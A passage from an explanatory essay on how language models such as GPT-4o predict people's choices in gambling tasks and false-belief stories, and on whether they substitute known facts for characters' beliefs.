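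GPT-4o therefore interpreted other people's choices much as people do. It is less certain that GPT-4o predicts choices as people would, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict how others would gamble. They cite an earlier study in which people expected others to be both less cautious and less reckless than themselves, which would bring their predictions closer to choices based on average payoffs.

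Later work offers only indirect support, because it concerns the choices that models make for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering choose the option with the highest average gain unless instructed otherwise. By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models distorted probabilities more than people did in one gambling task, and that some were more cautious than people and others more reckless. Models can still learn to predict less rational choices, as Centaur did when researchers trained it on experimental results.

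### Rational people who know all the facts

GPT-4o's predictions about gambles look as if it started by assuming people were perfectly rational, as Dennett's procedure does, and then didn't lower that estimate enough. It did adjust somewhat for who was choosing. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen. If it had only been working out which gamble was better, it would have given the same answers for both.

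This is some evidence that GPT-4o adopts part of the intentional stance by default. But the gambles are a poor test of whether it uses beliefs, because the participants could usually read the odds.

In the stories about the crisps and the snake, the characters' beliefs differ from the facts. The models usually make the mistake of predicting that the characters will report the mould and keep away from the toolbox, which would be sensible for someone who knew everything in the story. A model that predicts this may be treating people as rational agents who want to be safe and well, but using the facts in place of their beliefs. Its training as a helpful assistant may instead lead it to answer with what the neighbour ought to do, which would also explain why it so often judges people's ordinary behaviour to be unreasonable.

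If models use the facts in place of people's beliefs, this may be an efficient shortcut. People usually know most of what matters to them, so a predictor could use one record of the facts for everyone and only occasionally be wrong. Pressure towards simplicity would favour this over keeping a separate record of each person's beliefs, unless false beliefs were common enough in the training data to make the extra records worthwhile.

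Language models seem to have learned to do both. They can work out that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but may not use this unless a question or reminder brings it up. Reasoning before answering can have the same effect as a reminder. De Haan and colleagues saw Claude state each character's beliefs before answering, although the prompt hadn't told it to.
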